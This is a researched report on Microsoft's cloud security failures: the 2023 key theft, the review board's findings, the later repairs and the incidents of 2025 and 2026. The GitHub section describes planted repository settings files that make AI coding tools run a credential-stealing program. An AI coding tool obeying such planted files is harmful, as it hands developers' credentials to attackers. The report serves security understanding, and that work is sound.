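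The Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which provides news in countries that restrict the press, also said Microsoft had notified them. The media agency said some of its data might have been stolen, but no sensitive personal or security data. Other federal agencies that the reporters asked did not disclose any effects.

Microsoft sent more notices in the last week of June, over five months after it discovered the break-in. Some gave more detail to customers it had already notified, and others went to customers it had not notified before. Microsoft also began sharing the stolen emails with the affected customers, but Rappler reported that the company would not say how many customers or emails were involved.

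More than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities learned from the new notices that the hackers had read their emails to Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The state's General Land Office said the hackers had taken 11 of its messages, which were mostly about technical support and contained nothing that would help an attacker. Microsoft told the Texas Workforce Commission that its "email systems were impacted" but not what the hackers might have seen. A state cybersecurity official said that the hackers had breached Microsoft, not Texas, and that the exposed messages seemed to be routine.

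The intrusion also affected the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which reported a breach to the data protection regulator on 2 May. The Record's *Russian spies hacked UK government data and emails earlier this year* revealed the report that August. The hackers had taken correspondence held by Microsoft, and a government spokesperson said there was no evidence that they had entered the Home Office's own systems. British organisations must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so if the Home Office met this deadline, it learned that its data was involved more than three months after Microsoft discovered the intrusion.

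The regulator decided that no further action was necessary. When someone asked for a copy of the Home Office's report, the regulator confirmed that the report existed but refused to release it, partly on national security grounds (ICO, 2024).

These accounts suggest that the harm to customers was limited, but they come almost entirely from public bodies that answered journalists' questions or had to file reports. Companies whose secrets were in the stolen mail had less reason to disclose it. In August 2024 Microsoft repeated that it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised, but it still did not say how many customers' emails the hackers had read.

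## Was Microsoft's security worse than its rivals'?

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", partly because other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The evidence that Microsoft's security was worse than its rivals' is fairly strong for the systems that issue and check login tokens, but much weaker for its security as a whole, because there are no public figures for comparing how often hackers break into each cloud company.

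### The Board's seven reasons

The Board did not define "culture", but it wrote mostly about how Microsoft's managers weighed security against other goals. A single mistake is weak evidence of how they weighed it, since every large company makes mistakes. A decision that managers made knowingly, or left in place for years, is better evidence.

| The Board's reason | Is it evidence of culture? |
|---|---|
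| Avoidable errors let the hackers in | Partly. Stopping key rotation for two years was a choice, but the missing check in Exchange Online was a mistake |
| A customer, not Microsoft, noticed the theft | Partly. Microsoft had no alarm for forged tokens, although it could have built one |
| Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked | Yes, if the comparison is fair |
| Microsoft let a compromised laptop onto its network | Weakly. This was one device, though Microsoft's checks on companies it bought were loose |
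| Microsoft took six months to correct its account of the key's theft | **Yes.** Managers knew about the error and debated what to do |
| Russian hackers got into Microsoft's email a few months later | Partly. It shows a different weakness, but the Board did not investigate it |
| So many people depend on Microsoft that it must meet the highest standards | No. This is about how good its security should be, not how good it was |

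The Board accepted that any one of the failings "might be understandable" and based its conclusion on the pattern. This is reasonable, because the failings involved key management, the mail service, an acquired company and public statements. One team is unlikely to have been responsible for all of these, so the cause is probably something those parts of the company share. But an investigation this thorough would find a list of errors at most large companies, and the Board did not investigate Microsoft's rivals in the same way.

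The Board also said Microsoft had given security investment too low a priority. Its report contains no spending figures, so the Board seems to have inferred this from decisions such as the one to stop rotating keys.

In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Board said Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". After the Board's report, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave employees much the same instruction: "Do security." Former employees told ProPublica that Gates's memo worked well at first but that its effect faded, so the effect of Nadella's instruction may fade too.

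The Board made 25 recommendations. Besides an end to extra charges for security logs, the main ones were that:

- Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and hold managers to it
- Microsoft should consider putting off new features until its security had improved substantially
- CISA should check every year which protections the major cloud companies use, and publish the results, including the names of any that refuse to answer
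- cloud companies should tell the US government about every suspected state attack on their systems, even if no law requires it
- cloud companies should list all their flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including those that customers don't need to fix themselves

It also criticised the government's own rules for buying cloud services, which did not consistently require companies to handle signing keys and tokens safely.

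### How Google, Amazon and Oracle check a login

The Board described three other companies' designs. Each would have made a stolen key much less useful than the one Storm-0558 had.

After hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its identity system to use the stateful validation described earlier, recording as many of its tokens as possible in a database. Google's mail service would therefore have rejected a token that Storm-0558 had forged with a stolen key, because the database would have had no record of it. The attempt would also have alerted Google to the theft immediately, since a token with a valid signature but no record almost certainly means that somebody else has the key.

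Google still uses some tokens that it does not record. It shortened how long they stay valid and automated key rotation where possible, so a thief would have less time to find and use a working key.

Amazon's cloud avoids bearer tokens altogether for requests that use its Signature Version 4 method. Each user or program has its own secret, K, which it never sends to Amazon with a request. Instead, it uses K to calculate a temporary signing key. The calculation uses HMAC, a function that mixes a secret with some text to produce a number that nobody can reverse. Leaving out some fixed text, the formula is:

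signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(K, date), region), service)

The program then uses this signing key to sign the details of one request, such as "read this file". Amazon repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone intercepts the request and changes the file's name, the signatures no longer match. Someone who copies the signing key can use it only for one service, in one region, on one day, and cannot calculate K from it.

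Storm-0558 could not have used one stolen key to enter thousands of accounts in Amazon's system, because each user signs requests with a different secret. But Amazon needs these secrets, or something calculated from them, to check the signatures, so hackers who broke into the place where it keeps them could take many at once. The method also suits programs better than people. Someone who opens email in a browser has no such secret to sign with, so Microsoft could not easily have copied the method for Outlook.

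Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with its own key pair, so the theft of one private key would expose only that customer.

| | What the service checks | What a thief could do with one stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in 2023 | A token signed with a key that served all consumer accounts | Read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, because of the missing check |
| Google, where it records tokens | The signature and the token's record | Sign a token, but not get it accepted |
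| Amazon's Signature Version 4 | A signature on each request, made from one user's secret | Act as that user |
| Oracle | A signature on each request, made with one customer's key | Act within that customer's area |

The Board listed eight protections based on these and other companies' practices. It said each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion, but some would have helped far more than others. If Microsoft had replaced its keys automatically every month, as the Board suggested, the 2016 key would have been useless years before the hackers used it.

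Bound tokens, another item on the list, would have done much less. A bound token works only in a particular session or for a particular request, so a thief who copies it cannot use it elsewhere. But hackers who have the signing key can forge a new token and bind it to their own session. Bound tokens would mainly have helped the investigators, who lost time because they assumed that the hackers were reusing stolen tokens.

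### Is the comparison fair?

The Board seems to have relied on the rivals' own descriptions. Its footnotes for the three designs cite meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle, and it does not mention any independent tests. It recommended that CISA check the companies' protections every year, which suggests that nobody was already doing so.

The list of eight protections is also a stricter standard than it looks, because the Board said only that at least one major cloud company used each of them, not that any company used them all. Some of Microsoft's rivals may have lacked several. But the Board also found that every other major provider had worked to address the theft of login keys in the design of its systems, and that Microsoft had not done enough.

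Microsoft's slowness to rebuild its identity system as Google had was understandable in 2011 but hard to excuse by 2023. Google had an unusual reason to rebuild, since hackers had broken into its own systems. Microsoft's consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and replacing it would be slow and risky because so many people used it. But by then the attack on Google had been public for 13 years and the theft of RSA's secret keys for 12. At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in June 2024, Congressman Bennie Thompson said that every technology company had been on notice for more than a decade.

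A larger problem is that the Board compared the companies' protections but not how often hackers broke in. Better protections should lead to fewer break-ins, but nobody has shown that Google or Amazon had fewer. That would require knowing how often state hackers attacked each company and how often they succeeded. Even then, the figures would leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, so a company that was bad at detecting hackers could look safer than it was.

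Microsoft may also suffer more break-ins because more spies attack it. Thompson said it supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software, which includes word processing and email. Amazon has a larger share of the cloud market, 31% to Microsoft's 25% according to American Banker's *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'*, but a spy who wants to read diplomats' email has more reason to attack the company that runs it.

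Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft detected 345 million attacks on its customers every day and almost 4,000 password attacks on them every second (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). These figures match, since 4,000 a second is about 345 million a day. The attacks he counted therefore seem to be mostly or entirely guesses at passwords, which are easy to automate, so the total is a poor measure of how many skilled spies are trying to get in. His statement that Microsoft tracks over 300 state hacking groups is more relevant, but he did not say how many of them attack Microsoft itself, and there is no comparable figure for its rivals.

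Spies probably do attack Microsoft more than they attack most companies. This could explain why they get in more often, but not why Microsoft kept a seven-year-old key in service or waited six months to correct a public statement. A company that knows it is a frequent target also has more reason to be careful.

By 2023 Microsoft was probably behind its main rivals in protecting its login keys. It is unknown whether Google or Amazon would have done better against the same hackers in other respects, such as securing old test accounts.

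### Who sat on the Board

After the report, Smith complained that the Board included executives from Google and other competitors. According to ProPublica, he called it "a mistake" to let a company's competitors review it and warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had.

This objection would be serious if those executives had worked on the report, but they did not. Three private-sector members stepped aside, including the Board's usual deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google. Of the twelve people who took part, eight were federal officials and the other four came from a think tank, a bank, Verizon and a non-profit security organisation. One of those four, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security, but had left it by then. Government ethics lawyers cleared all twelve to take part.

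CISA's FAQ, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), said the Department of Homeland Security had recused four board members, but ProPublica counted six recusals, including three officials whose agencies sent replacements. The department would not explain why the officials had stepped aside.

If the competitors influenced the Board, they did so through their evidence. Google, Amazon and Oracle told the Board about their own security, and they had an obvious interest in looking better than Microsoft. But Microsoft knew its rivals' technology well enough to object to a false comparison, and it accepted the Board's findings. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, one of the twelve, also praised Microsoft after the report came out, writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" to improve its basic security.

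The Board's dependence on voluntary cooperation was a weakness. The Board could not demand documents, its members were unpaid, and it had no full-time staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* pointed out that companies often use attorney-client privilege to shield what they learn about an attack, as Microsoft did when the Board asked about its uncorrected statement.

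Senator Ron Wyden worried instead that a board made up mostly of federal officials would avoid criticising federal agencies. He suspected this was a key reason it never reviewed SolarWinds, despite the White House's order. The Board started with a dangerous flaw in the widely used software Log4j, which its chair, Robert Silvers, considered more urgent.

In its draft report, the GAO said the Board had not carried out the president's order and recommended that it still do so. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the Log4j report and earlier research had met the order's "intent", and the GAO dropped the recommendation. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes.

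Wyden said that "real oversight" after SolarWinds might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. The department answered that the two cases were quite different and that a review would not necessarily have found the same gaps. The department is probably right about the details, since the SolarWinds hackers stole customers' keys, not the consumer signing key. But a review would probably have asked how Microsoft handled warnings about forged logins, and one of the company's former engineers spoke at length about that.

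### The engineer who warned about forged logins

Andrew Harris worked in a Microsoft team that responded to hacks of the company's most sensitive customers. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a technology company, he began to study AD FS, the software that many organisations used to run their own login servers. He realised that hackers could steal such a server's key and use it to forge SAML statements with very little trace, as the SolarWinds hackers later did. ProPublica published his account on 13 June 2024.

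Harris said he first took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws the company will fix. The center declined to act because hackers would first need to break into the customer's own server. It considered that server the "security boundary", a term that former employees said had no formal definition at the time.

He then proposed a temporary measure. Microsoft could tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, which lets people log in once and then open almost everything they use at work. According to Harris, a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but gave several reasons for refusing:

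- a public warning would alert hackers
- the change would disrupt federal employees, who logged in with smart cards
- it might cost Microsoft a share of a huge Pentagon cloud contract
- it would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to log in twice

Harris recalled the manager calling it "a business decision, not a technical one".

He raised the matter again in 2017, when CyberArk published the method, and left the company in August 2020. Four months later, after the SolarWinds campaign became public, Microsoft advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on.

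Microsoft did not dispute the account. It said its assessment "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk gave some support for this when it told ProPublica that it had described the method to a private group of about ten researchers from various companies, and they were dismissive. But Microsoft's reply does not address Harris's main accusation, that managers let sales decide a security question.

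The accusation depends largely on Harris's memory of private conversations. He now works for CrowdStrike, and the product manager did not return ProPublica's calls. Three anonymous former colleagues remembered Harris complaining about the decision at the time, so he probably did not invent the story later. A former New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him and they had discussed how to protect the department.

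Other former employees described incentives that would explain such decisions. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response centre for four years, said that people in Azure were promoted for "the next new shiny thing", not for fixing security bugs. The centre was short of staff and received hundreds or thousands of reports a month. Dustin Childs, another former employee, said its staff learned to look for reasons not to fix a flaw.

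All of this fits the Board's view of Microsoft's culture, but it does not show that the culture was worse than its rivals', because ProPublica did not examine theirs. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former bosses, thought the same pressures affected the whole industry, since companies with shareholders want their share price to rise. Azure's managers may have felt these pressures more strongly than Amazon's, because Amazon was far ahead in the cloud market and Nadella wanted to catch up.

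### Smith's testimony

Smith appeared before the House committee on the day ProPublica published the story. He accepted responsibility for every finding in the Board's report and apologised to those affected. He said that sixteen of the recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them through its Secure Future Initiative.

The day before, Microsoft's directors had approved tying part of the most senior executives' annual bonuses to security. Every employee's twice-yearly review would also cover it. This was a sensible answer to the complaints about incentives, though managers would presumably still earn more by selling more.

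Smith had taken a very different tone in 2021, when he told the Senate that hackers had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service" in the SolarWinds campaign. He also said Microsoft had seen forged SAML statements in only 15% of the 60 cases it had identified by then. His denial is defensible if "vulnerability" means a coding error, since the hackers needed control of a customer's server before they could forge anything. But he also told Congress that Microsoft had learned of the method in 2017, when CyberArk published it. If Harris is right, some people at Microsoft knew earlier.

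Thompson raised this at the hearing and said that Microsoft needed to be more transparent. He also pointed to Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. Microsoft had announced it in the same month that it promised to put security first, then changed its plans after experts objected. In his written testimony, Smith presented the change as an example of the new culture, but the episode could equally be an example of the old one, since Microsoft had announced Recall before dealing with the objections.

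The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices. He asked the government to impose consequences on countries that hack American systems. The request was fair, but such consequences would not have fixed Microsoft's failure to replace an old signing key.

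### What followed

The Board could recommend changes but not impose penalties, and it did not last long enough to check whether Microsoft had made the changes. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Its memo referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Communications of the ACM's *Trump Administration Dismisses Members of All DHS Advisory Panels, including CSRB*. Gizmodo reported that the department told the dismissed members they were welcome to reapply. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into large telephone companies.

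Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had served on other committees at the department, called the dismissals "a dangerous move, based solely on politics" in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He expected the new committees to tell the department what it wanted to hear. Nothing suggests that the dismissals were connected to Microsoft, since they covered every committee.

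In a letter on 10 September, Wyden (2025) also asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". The letter concerned ransomware rather than spying. His main example was a 2024 attack on the hospital group Ascension, in which criminals stole the data of 5.6 million patients. He blamed insecure default settings in Windows.

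Wyden also argued that the market could not correct the problem. He wrote that Microsoft had become "like an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims" and that its customers had "no choice" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). Thompson made a milder version of this point in 2024, when he said that a reported 25% to 30% of Microsoft's government revenue came from contracts without competition. If customers can't easily leave, a company loses little by neglecting their security. Microsoft's share price roughly doubled between the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign and the hearing, mostly because of its success in cloud computing and AI.

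No US regulator appears to have penalised Microsoft for the intrusions of 2020 to 2024.

Members of Congress are trying to create a new review board. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal body to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

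## What has Microsoft repaired, and does it work?

Microsoft says it has repaired most of the failures that let the hackers in. Its signing keys are now much harder to steal, and no public sign has emerged that anyone has stolen one since 2023. But in July 2025 a researcher found a way into nearly every organisation's tenant without a stolen key, because another Microsoft service had left out a check on a token.

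The repairs are part of the Secure Future Initiative, to which Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers by September 2024. Nearly all the figures below come from four progress reports the company has published since then, using measures it chose and calculated itself.

### The repairs

| What went wrong | Repair | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers obtained a copy of a consumer signing key | Hardware security modules for the keys, and confidential virtual machines for the programs that sign tokens | Modules in use since September 2024. About 95% of Entra ID's signing machines moved by November 2025 |
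| Staff stopped replacing consumer keys | Automatic rotation | Finished by September 2024 |
| Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for work email | One standard library for checking tokens | 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Microsoft had no alarm for forged tokens | Hidden markers in genuine tokens, and stateful validation | "High coverage for critical tokens", November 2025 |
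| An old test account had no second factor | Phishing-resistant login | 99.97% of "user/device pairs", July 2026 |
| An old test application had power over the corporate tenant | Removal of unused tenants and applications, and fewer powerful permissions | 1.4 million applications removed by July 2026. Cuts to permissions 78% complete in November 2025 |

The change to the signing keys is the most important. According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), hardware security modules generate and store the keys for both the work and consumer systems, and software replaces the keys automatically. Microsoft had also used the new system to create every key then in use, which matters because a key moved from the old system could have left copies behind.

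Microsoft doesn't know how Storm-0558 got its key. The April 2025 edition of *Securing our future* says only that the changes help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". But this repair depends less on knowing how the theft happened than the September 2023 repairs did, because a key that never leaves its module can't turn up in a crash dump, a backup or an engineer's folder.

A separate signing service decides what each token should contain and then requests a signature from the module. An intruder who controlled that service could get a token signed in anyone's name without copying the key. Microsoft has therefore been moving its signing services into confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. It moved the consumer service first, by April 2025, and reported that November that about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines had followed. If the remaining 5%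 can sign with the same keys, they would be an intruder's best targets.

The standard library addresses the missing check in Exchange Online. It lets Microsoft write and correct each check in one place, but any mistake in the library affects every service that uses it.

Progress on detecting forgeries is harder to judge. By September 2024 Microsoft had begun checking tokens for undisclosed data that its identity system puts in genuine ones, but few services did this yet. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended this check only as an extra warning. Stateful validation, which checks each token against a record of those issued, is much stronger. Microsoft has made it an objective, but the wording, "high coverage for critical tokens", includes no number or definition of "critical".

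Microsoft also now keeps the identity system's security logs for two years. If it had done so earlier, it might know how the 2016 key was lost. Other services are further behind, with 72% of them recording security events in the company's standard format by November 2025.

### What the percentages leave exposed

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
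| Entra ID tokens that the standard library checks | 73% | 90% | 94% | No figure given |
| Phishing-resistant login | Complete in production systems only | 92% of employees' everyday accounts | 99.6% of "employees and devices" | 99.97% of "user/device pairs" |
| Credentials that work only inside their own boundary | No figure given | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | Another 560,000 | No figure given |
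| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | No figure given | Another 83,000 | 1.4 million |
| Objectives with at least significant progress | No figure given | 16 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 18 |

Microsoft's login protection has probably improved a good deal, but the rise in its figures from 92% to 99.97% doesn't measure by how much, because Microsoft changed what it was counting. In April 2025 it counted accounts. The November edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) referred to "employees and devices", and the July edition, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), to pairs of a user and a device. Suppose an employee has a laptop, a phone and an old tablet, and only the tablet still accepts a weak login. Two of the three pairs pass, but a hacker could still get into the account through the tablet.

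A count of employees' devices may also miss the kind of account that Midnight Blizzard used, because an old test account doesn't belong to any particular employee or device. Microsoft's work on tenants is more relevant, since new test tenants now come with secure settings and a time limit.

In November 2025 Microsoft also expanded its token measure, which tracks use of the standard library, to include the consumer system and internal identity systems. This was overdue, since the stolen key had come from the consumer system, but the 94% figure Microsoft published still covers only Entra ID.

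The 98.7% figure concerns credentials that cross a boundary, such as a password stored in a test tenant that also works in the corporate one. Microsoft wrote that some of these had "allowed token re-creation across tenants". Midnight Blizzard similarly crossed from a test tenant to the corporate tenant, through an application. Since April 2025, the share of credentials that still cross a boundary has fallen from about 6% to 1.3%.

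The remaining 1.3% could still be a large number of credentials, but Microsoft has not published the total. If it had 100,000 such credentials, 1,300 would remain, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one application. The remaining credentials are also unlikely to be a random sample, because engineers tend to fix the easy cases first and leave old systems that might break, which are the systems hackers look for. How much harm the 1.3% could do depends on what each credential gives access to, which the percentage doesn't show.

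The counts of deleted tenants and applications have a similar problem, because Microsoft does not say how many remain or how many of the deleted ones were dangerous. It is also unclear whether the 1.4 million applications are a running total. The programme to cut powerful permissions is a better guide to progress, because the 2023 intrusion did its damage through the test application's permissions. Two years later, more than a fifth of that work remained.

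Microsoft does not expect to finish everything. It wrote in 2024 that "in many cases we will never achieve 100%", because the amount of work keeps changing. This is fair, since engineers create new applications all the time. But overall progress has been slow by Microsoft's own scoring. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five objectives as nearly complete, the same number as in April. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three that had reached their target and three more that were close.

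### The actor-token flaw

The best outside test of the repairs came by accident. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw while preparing conference talks that could have let him take over nearly any tenant. The exceptions were probably those in the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments, which use their own signing keys. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

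Mollema explained in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw involved two old parts of Microsoft's cloud. One issues "Actor tokens", which let a Microsoft service such as Exchange act for a user when it contacts another service. The other is Azure AD Graph, an interface that programs use to read and change an organisation's Entra ID settings.

An Actor token has a valid signature and identifies the tenant it came from. Exchange puts it inside a second, unsigned token that identifies the user, so anyone who holds an Actor token can put any user's name in the second one. The Actor token works for 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it before then. Customers' own login rules do not apply to it.

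This design was already risky within one tenant. The flaw was that Azure AD Graph did not check whether the tenant on the outer token matched the tenant on the Actor token inside it. Mollema found this when he changed the tenant number on the outer token to that of another test tenant. He expected a refusal, but the error was only that the user didn't exist there, which meant Azure AD Graph had accepted the token and looked for the user.

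A hacker could have used the flaw like this:

1. Set up a tenant and obtain an Actor token in it.
2. Look up the target's tenant number, which is public.
3. Guess the internal number of any user there. Microsoft assigns these numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours.
4. Write both numbers on an outer token and use it to list the organisation's top administrators.
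5. Write a new outer token in an administrator's name and take control.

The hacker could then create accounts, give applications access to mail, or reach anything the organisation kept in Azure. Customers had no log that would show someone reading their settings through this interface. Changes usually left an entry, but it would have looked like an administrator's work except that it combined the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for that combination.

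A hacker could also have used the flaw to move quickly from tenant to tenant, with two requests for each. This was possible because organisations often invite outsiders into their tenants as guests, and a guest's entry includes the user number from their home tenant. Mollema thought Microsoft's own tenant would be among the first compromised, because its consultants are often guests of its customers. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, so the speed is an estimate.

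This case closely resembles the 2023 intrusion. In both, the signature was genuine, but the service failed to check whether it came from the right place.

| | 2023 intrusion | 2025 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What a hacker needed | A stolen Microsoft signing key | A tenant of their own |
| The missing check | Does the signing key belong to this issuer? | Does the Actor token come from this tenant? |
| What it opened | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox | Nearly any tenant, including mail and Azure |
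| What customers could see | Mail being opened, if they had the premium log | Changes, but not reading of settings |
| Known use | Spies read mail at 22 organisations | None |

Two of Microsoft's best-known repairs would not have stopped an attack of this kind. Keeping the signing key in its module would not have helped, because Entra ID had signed the Actor token correctly. Phishing-resistant login would not have helped either, because the hacker never logged in as the administrator. A third repair, the standard library, might have helped, but only if Azure AD Graph used it to check Actor tokens. Microsoft had said three months earlier that the library checked 90% of Entra ID tokens for its own applications. It hasn't said whether Azure AD Graph was among the exceptions or whether the figure included Actor tokens.

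Practical 365 noted that the flaw had gone undetected during the first 20 months of the Secure Future Initiative. The criticism is fair, because a missing check on tokens was one of the main failures the programme set out to repair. The delay also suggests that Microsoft had concentrated on its newer systems, while the danger was in an old interface that few engineers thought about.

Microsoft handled the report well. Mollema sent it on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide by 17 July. It also looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. In August it stopped outsiders from obtaining Actor tokens for the interface. In September it listed the flaw publicly, as the Board had recommended for cloud flaws, even though customers had nothing to install. It published 53 such listings in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

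The public notice was brief, however, and SecurityWeek argued that it could give customers a false sense of security. Microsoft also told Mollema that it had found no abuse in its internal records. Customers have to trust Microsoft on this, because they could not see who had read their data. Mollema complained that Microsoft had not revealed how many of its services still use Actor tokens.

### Engineers in China

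The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. To satisfy the department's citizenship rules, Microsoft had "digital escorts" supervise them. The escorts were US citizens with security clearances, but they often knew much less than the engineers, and some were former soldiers with little coding experience. Escorts who didn't understand the engineers' commands were unlikely to notice harmful ones.

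Microsoft had begun using escorts about a decade earlier, which helped it win federal cloud contracts. The company said it had told the government about the practice. But according to ProPublica, the security plan Microsoft gave the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded that foreign engineers should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's systems. ProPublica reported that the department banned suppliers in September 2025 from using staff in China for this work and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a separate government cloud for other agencies. It declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other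 foreign countries would take over the Defense Department work.

No public evidence shows that a Chinese spy used this access, but the risk was real. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that people and companies in China would find it hard to refuse a direct request. The Secure Future Initiative's figures don't measure this risk, because an engineer who works through an escort doesn't need to steal a key or guess a password.

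### The 2026 break-ins at GitHub

On 5 June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's public code repositories after someone added malicious files to at least one of them. Nobody has publicly established who did it, but the most likely culprit is a criminal group called TeamPCP, or someone using software it had released. There is no sign that a state was involved.

On 18 May, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, discovered that an employee had installed a poisoned extension for a code editor. The attackers used the employee's computer to copy internal repositories. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) said the attackers' claim of about 3,800 repositories was broadly consistent with its findings. The Next Web reported that TeamPCP claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) said the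 repositories contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data.

GitHub began replacing its most important secrets the same day. It later replaced a signing key that customers use to confirm that updates to GitHub's self-hosted product are genuine, and described this as a precaution. It had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, though some of the stolen repositories contained excerpts of support conversations.

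On 19 May, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft software package with about 417,000 downloads a month. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* reports that several security companies traced the attack to secrets stolen from GitHub's automation service and linked it to TeamPCP. The package's hosts withdrew the malicious versions within hours.

The June attack used the same contributor account. The security company StepSecurity found that the attackers had added settings files to a repository (The Hacker News, 2026). When a developer opened the repository in a code editor or an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, the files made the tool run a program that stole credentials.

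StepSecurity offered three explanations for the reuse of the account:

- Microsoft had not fully replaced the account's credentials after the May attack
- the contributor's computer had become infected again
- the attackers had used someone else's credentials and put the contributor's name on the change

The first explanation would be the most embarrassing, since Microsoft had learned in 2024 how long stolen secrets can stay useful. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) treated it as probable and assumed that the same attackers were responsible. But TeamPCP had publicly released its worm, a program that spreads by itself, in mid-May. The June attack apparently involved a variant called Miasma, which other criminals could have made. OpenSourceMalware called the evidence for a link to that worm circumstantial.

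Many of the 73 repositories may have contained nothing harmful. GitHub disabled them all within 105 seconds, apparently by an automated process, and seems to have chosen them partly by who owned them. Microsoft confirmed only that it was investigating "potential malicious content" and had notified a small number of customers. Microsoft later restored the repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). Microsoft analysts had published a study of Miasma three days before the attack.

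Anyone could already read the code in these repositories, so the danger was that the attackers could change it, which the SolarWinds hackers had been unable to do at Microsoft in 2020. Nothing public suggests that these attackers changed the code that runs Microsoft's cloud. The episode does show a gap in the programme's figures. In November 2025 Microsoft reported finding and fixing 99.5% of working secrets in its code, but that figure may not include secrets kept in an automation service.

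### Attacks on customers

In July 2025 Chinese hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, which organisations run on their own machines. The flaws were Microsoft's mistakes, but the hackers broke into customers' servers, not Microsoft's cloud, and customers had to install the repair themselves. The attacks are therefore evidence about the quality of Microsoft's software, but provide little evidence about whether the company has protected its signing keys or its corporate network.

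A campaign in autumn 2026 is easier to confuse with the earlier intrusions because it took place inside Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The hackers took over the identities of several cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' IT. ConnectWise's customers had given these applications access to their Microsoft tenants, so the hackers could log in to those tenants as the applications.

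The attackers automated much of the work with the AI hacking framework ARTEX. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they reached more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 login attempts a minute. In several cases they went from choosing a target to gaining powerful access in less than three hours.

Microsoft said that most of the hackers' attempts to break into the organisations they reached failed, but that they gained lasting, powerful access at many (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that Storm-0940 usually keeps its access by adding its own credentials to existing OAuth applications. The SolarWinds hackers did the same in 2020.

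Nothing in these accounts suggests that Storm-0940 entered Microsoft's network or used one of its keys. Better protection for Microsoft's employees would not have stopped the group, because the weak point was the access that customers had given to a supplier. Microsoft now requires everyone who uses Azure to log in with a second factor, but an application logs in without a person to supply one.

### Preparing for quantum computers

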